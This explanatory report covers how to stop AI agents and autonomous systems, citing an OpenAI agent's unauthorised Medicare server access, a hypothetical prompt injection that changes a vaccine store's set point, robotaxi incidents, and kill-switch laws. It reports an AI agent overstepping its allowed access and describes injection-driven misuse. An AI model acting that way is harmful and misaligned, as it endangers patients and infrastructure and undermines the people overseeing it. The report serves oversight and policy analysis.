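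The Medicare access took longer to find because nobody was looking for it. OpenAI discovered it in a later review of training and test runs, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) numbers in the billions. The article draws on emails and messages the government released in November. OpenAI's email notice reached a mailbox for tip-offs from the public at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it at 2.12 p.m. the next day, more than 35 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

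The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no sign that the agent had read patients' records, deleted data or set up continuing access. But the agent had created a small test file on the server. Anyone else who found the flaw during the 84 days between the access and the email could presumably have exploited it too.

The government's own systems had not detected the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an investigation into why, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. The blog Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports in *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) that in November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. Other agencies therefore cannot yet learn from them.

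OpenAI has since changed how it monitors its models. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff can now stop training if a model misuses the internet (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). He said real-time alarms had allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). That would be much faster than 84 days, but it is the company's own account of one case.

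### When the agent can reach equipment

The six steps are not enough if the agent holds credentials to a building system that runs heating, ventilation and doors, or to an engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program a plant's controllers. Controllers keep following the last program or set point they received, even if the agent that sent it no longer exists.

Suppose an agent manages the temperatures in a clinic, and an injected instruction makes it change a vaccine store's set point from 5 to 15 degrees. Staff notice within two minutes, end the agent's process and revoke its credentials, but the store's controller is still set to 15 degrees. If the store warms by 2 degrees an hour and the vaccines spoil above 8 degrees, staff have about an hour and a half to find the change and reverse it. A security team that considers the incident closed after revoking the credentials may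 lose the vaccines.

When an agent controls physical equipment, someone who knows the process should check its condition while others stop the agent. If the agent adjusts set points throughout the day, revoking its access leaves the equipment without its usual controller, so a conventional controller has to take over with safe values. Cutting the network can leave the control room unable to monitor the plant, so staff may need to be at the machines first. Even an expired token can cause trouble, because if the login service is down and the agent can't renew the token, a building it controls is left with the agent's last settings.

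An engineering workstation is the more dangerous of the two, because it can change the program that decides how a controller responds. The intruders at Petro Rabigh used one to reach the safety controllers. After stopping an agent with access to an engineering workstation, staff have to compare the program in every controller the agent could reach with a trusted copy. If the agent already holds the login, an intruder who compromises it also gets the access that the AI-assisted attacker in Monterrey failed to get by guessing passwords.

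Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, calls the recent agent incidents near-misses for infrastructure. He writes in the trade magazine POWER that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while companies take months to discover an intrusion and recover. He cites no study for either figure, and his company has a commercial interest in the subject. His advice is still sound. He recommends giving each account only the access it needs, dividing networks into separate parts and regularly saving known-safe copies of the system's state.

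### One identity for each agent

OpenAI had given many of its test environments the same credential for the internal software service. Sharing a credential makes an agent harder to stop because the operator cannot tell from the log which agent used it, and revoking it cuts off every agent at once. If about 1,200 agents share one credential and 700 of them misbehave, the operator has to stop the other 500 as well or let all of them continue. If each agent had its own credential, the operator could revoke the credentials of those 700 and investigate the rest. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July.

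A separate identity also lets an operator set narrower permissions. An agent that drafts maintenance reports needs to read temperatures but not change them. If it occasionally has to change a setting, a person can approve a token that works for one controller and expires after 15 minutes. OWASP's review recommends such narrowly limited credentials, along with network isolation, control over who can publish software, and monitoring of what agents do.

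CISA and ASD's ACSC advise industrial plants to only export data to an agent. The agent then needs no login to the plant, so there is none to revoke.

GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes the first publication from Australia's AI Safety Institute as a framework for managing risks when the agents of different organisations interact, such as those of a company and its suppliers. Access is harder to revoke in that case. A building's owner can cancel its own agent's credentials, but if the maintenance contractor's agent is causing trouble, the owner can only block its access to the building. The contractor has to stop the agent, which may also have access to other customers' buildings. Each side therefore needs an emergency contact at the other who answers at any hour, since an email to a general mailbox can go unanswered for more than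 a day.

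## Who must be able to stop these systems, and what does the law require?

The people who first see that a machine has gone wrong often cannot stop it. A passenger may notice a robotaxi's mistake and a police officer may be standing in front of the car, while the regulator that can ban it may hear about the incident days later. Five parties may need to stop such a system.

| Party | What it can usually stop | Main limit |
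|---|---|---|
| User on the spot | One machine, with a button or a request | May not know what the machine is about to do |
| Operating company | One machine or a whole fleet | Needs a working link and staff who notice the problem |
| Manufacturer | Every machine it can update remotely | May act against the operator's wishes |
| Police and emergency services | A machine within reach, by blocking it or calling the operator | Rarely have access to the controls |
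| Regulator | A service, or one use of it | Takes days, and relies on the company to obey |

People with power over the same machine come into conflict when they want different things from it. A frightened passenger may want a robotaxi to stop on the hard shoulder, where a fire engine needs to pass. A manufacturer with remote access may want to install a security fix at once, while the bus company wants to wait until the evening. Someone at the scene may also know that a vehicle must not move. In October 2023, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

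Giving more people the power to stop a machine also gives an intruder more people to impersonate. People can stop some machines without impersonating anyone, as activists in San Francisco did in 2023 when they immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. It makes sense to let many people order a car in slow traffic to stop, but very few order it to move again. On a power grid, where stopping itself does harm, only a few people should be able to order a stop or a restart.

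### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo designs its driving system and runs the taxi service, so the manufacturer and the operator cannot disagree. The other parties that may need to stop its cars are the police and the regulator, and both had to in November 2026.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers blocked the car with their vehicles, and that it then stayed back with the other traffic.

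On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban did not apply to city streets.

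Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled the cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), explains that a car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or drive into one at speed because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The November incidents raise the question of who decides when a stopped system may restart. Engadget calls the May pause voluntary, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV referred to a "prior restriction", so it is unclear how much say the regulator had in the July return. This time the DMV will decide, after reviewing evidence that the cars can detect and respond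 to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo responded that its recent encounters with construction zones on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and the Los Angeles Times found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. The ban can still be reasonable even if both are true, because a low average crash rate is weak evidence of safety in a rare situation where many cars share the same fault, especially when people are on foot beside fast traffic.

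The state's order applied only within the state, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the day of the ban. Eight days later it filed two federal recalls, described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to remedy.

The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A hand signal is a stop command that the AI controller itself has to recognise, so it fails whenever the AI misreads the scene. Like a written sign, it also doesn't prove who gave it.

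### Could the police reach Waymo?

The Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the Interstate 280 incident, but this does not mean officers had tried to reach the company and failed. The car was right beside them, so blocking it was quicker than telephoning. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 900 metres during a half-minute call.

Waymo was hard to reach during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. City dispatchers spent most of their calls to its hotline on hold. According to the California State Assembly, the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets.

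The hotline had worked better earlier that year, when a single car needed help after a fire beside a freeway. The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) describes how a Highway Patrol officer called Waymo's dispatch, got permission to take the wheel, and drove the car the wrong way off the freeway to a car park. The contrast suggests that the number of people answering calls matters more than whether a hotline exists. An attack on a whole fleet would resemble the blackout, with many cars needing help at once.

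Passengers, like the police, may be unable to stop a self-driving car. In May 2026 Elliot Slade was in a Waymo on Highway 101 when it reached a construction zone. It "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", he told ABC7 (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). CBS News reported that police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

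### What California now requires

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice link in the car. The person who answers must know the car's situation. Remote staff must also be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow the instructions of emergency workers. The blackout, the freeway fire and Slade's ride all happened before 1 July, so they don't show how well the 30-second rule works.

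These rules come closer than most to requiring a working way to stop a car, but they are weaker on controls in the car itself. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists access to manual override systems among the requirements. But according to the Assembly paper, the requirement to give emergency workers instructions and help applies if a car has such a system. If it doesn't, an officer still depends on the company's remote link.

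Local emergency officials can also send companies a geofence message, which marks an area that the cars must leave and avoid. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet out, although cars stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave. An officer inside the area might be telling a car to stay where it is, and the company has to let that instruction override the geofence message. Otherwise, the car could drive over a fire hose to comply with the message. The company also has to check that each message is genuine, since a forged one could clear every robotaxi from a district or send them all into the same few streets.

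The DMV itself gained more moderate powers. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. It revoked the permit after the pedestrian's injury that October, amid claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash. The DMV can now limit a fleet's size, area and hours, or the roads and weather in which it drives, and it can require a person in the car. The freeway ban is a restriction of this kind. A regulator is more likely to act early if it can restrict a service without closing it.

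Police officers can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The Assembly paper dates this power from 1 January 2026, but *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, gives 1 July. The later date fits better with rules adopted in April. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. The notice has no set penalty and, according to the Assembly paper, officers have no clear way to check that the company has passed it on.

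To get a permit, a company has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence in at least 14 areas. The DMV evaluates it and may bring in outside experts. A company with ordinary cars also has to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer a commercial service. Most of those miles provide little evidence about how well an emergency stop works, and none about how the car would withstand an intruder. Since 2018, the state has also required driverless cars to meet industry standards for defence against cyberattacks, but this rule does not require the stop to still work if an attack succeeds.

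Companies must also explain how a car stops safely if its driving system fails. Such a failure led to a crash in 2021, when a rounding error shut down a Pony.AI test car's driving system and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Companies must now also report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, how long it was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. The DMV previously learned of such cases from social media and news reports. The required reports could give outsiders their first reliable count of stops that went wrong.

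Companies objected that the safety case goes further than industry definitions and that outside experts might leak company secrets. The DMV rejected the first complaint and promised confidentiality contracts for the second. Covington thinks federal vehicle law might override some of the design rules, including the one for a voice link. The Teamsters union has threatened to sue. Some local politicians want more control, because only state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. State senator Dave Cortese told Baron that Waymo was expanding fast "with as little local control as possible" (*In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

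### A stop, a security process or a plan

Laws that sound alike can require very different things. One may require that a machine actually stop, another that its maker manage security risks, and a third only that someone write a policy.

| Rule | Working stop | Security | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 robotaxi rules | Yes, by remote staff | Industry standards | The DMV, mainly from the company's evidence |
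| EU AI Act, for critical infrastructure | Yes, where appropriate | Yes | Usually the supplier itself |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, for most machines | Yes | An independent body for some uses of machine learning, otherwise often the manufacturer |
| UN Regulation 155 | No | Yes, as a management process | The vehicle approval authority |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | No | Only within a general risk policy | Nobody named |
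| US market-access rule | Automatic limits on orders | Not its purpose | The trading firm, with government inspections |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Recommended | Recommended | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, which Sharma and Pursiainen explain covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. An AI that controls the pressure in a gas main would probably qualify, but one that predicts next month's gas bills would not.

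The Act allows such a system to run without a person approving each action, but people must be able to oversee it. Under Article 14, the person in charge must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to ignore or override the AI's output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The words "safe state" allow for systems that nobody can simply switch off. But the article sets no time limit, so a ten-minute procedure might comply at a reservoir but be too slow to be of use on a power grid.

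Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to change their use, outputs or performance, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. It does not expressly require the stop button in Article 14 to keep working after such an attempt succeeds. A regulator could reasonably read the two articles together as requiring this, since a stop button that an intruder can disable provides little oversight, but an explicit requirement would be safer.

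Suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure normally assess their own systems under the Act, without an independent inspector. Sharma and Pursiainen criticize laws of this kind more broadly for setting boundaries but rarely spelling out what to do within them, and they point to international standards for the missing detail. One of these, ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, covers how people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can. Standards like this could define "a stop button" precisely enough for an engineer to test it.

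None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Companies had argued that they could not prepare while the technical standards were unfinished, and civil-society groups had objected to weakening the Act before it had been tried. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so the delay gives more systems time to qualify. The exemption could last a long time in a plant where equipment lasts 15 years.

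These articles mostly do not apply to cars and aircraft. The EU regulates those through their own approval laws and can add similar requirements to those laws later.

### Machines and road vehicles

The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and covers equipment such as factory robots. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and software essential to safety must be protected from deliberate corruption. It must be possible at all times to correct machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. The regulation covers both emergency stops and protection against attackers more clearly than the AI Act does.

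It also goes further on testing by requiring an independent body to assess machine learning that performs a safety function and can change its own behaviour, such as a system that learns to detect people near a saw. A manufacturer that tests its own emergency stop is likely to test for the faults it has already thought of, which is a particular weakness when the danger is an intruder. Manufacturers tend to dislike independent assessments because they take time and money.

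UN Regulation 155 applies to road vehicles in the countries that have adopted it, including all EU members. A manufacturer must run a cyber security management system, a set of procedures for finding risks, testing defences, and detecting and responding to attacks on vehicles already sold. An approval authority checks these procedures at least every three years. It also examines each type of vehicle and runs some tests of its own. Since July 2024 the EU has required this for every new car sold.

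Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics did not meet the regulation. But a car can meet it without giving its owner, the police or anyone else a way to stop the car. The United States has not adopted the regulation, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

### The duty that Montana dropped

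Montana's 2025 law on AI in critical infrastructure requires a written policy, a weaker duty than the original bill proposed. The bill that the Montana Legislature first considered would have required anyone using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable that control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, and to review and test each year a plan for running the facility without the AI.

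The enacted text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), contains none of this. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown duty. After deploying the system, the organisation using the AI must develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. A plan prepared under federal rules meets this requirement. The Act sets no deadline, names no inspector and provides no penalty for having no policy.

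Even this duty applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. It excludes AI that performs "a narrow procedural task", so an owner might argue that a model that only adjusts a valve is exempt.

The Act may also make it harder for Montana to restore the shutdown duty by regulation. Its main purpose is to protect the private use of computers from government restrictions, which must now be "demonstrably necessary" and serve a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI and return to human control as one such interest, but the enacted version lists having a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still defend a shutdown rule in court, though the enacted text supports such a rule less than the original bill did.

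Accounts of the law differ because its old description is still in use. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", next to the date the governor signed it. Anyone who read only that title would think Montana had one of the strictest rules in the country.

### Trading limits and voluntary advice

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to automatically block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these limits itself, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. Checking every order before it reaches the exchange adds a delay, and some firms had complained that this would slow their trading.

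The rule was already in force in 2012, when Knight Capital's unconnected limit failed to stop its trading. Inspectors can examine a firm's controls, but nobody outside the firm has to test them before trading begins. The EU goes further for automated trading by requiring firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

For most industrial plants in the United States, the closest thing to a rule on stopping an AI controller is the joint guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners. Its advice on failsafes and fallbacks resembles Montana's original bill, but the law does not require plants to follow it. Plants that do follow it have to check for themselves whether their failsafes work.
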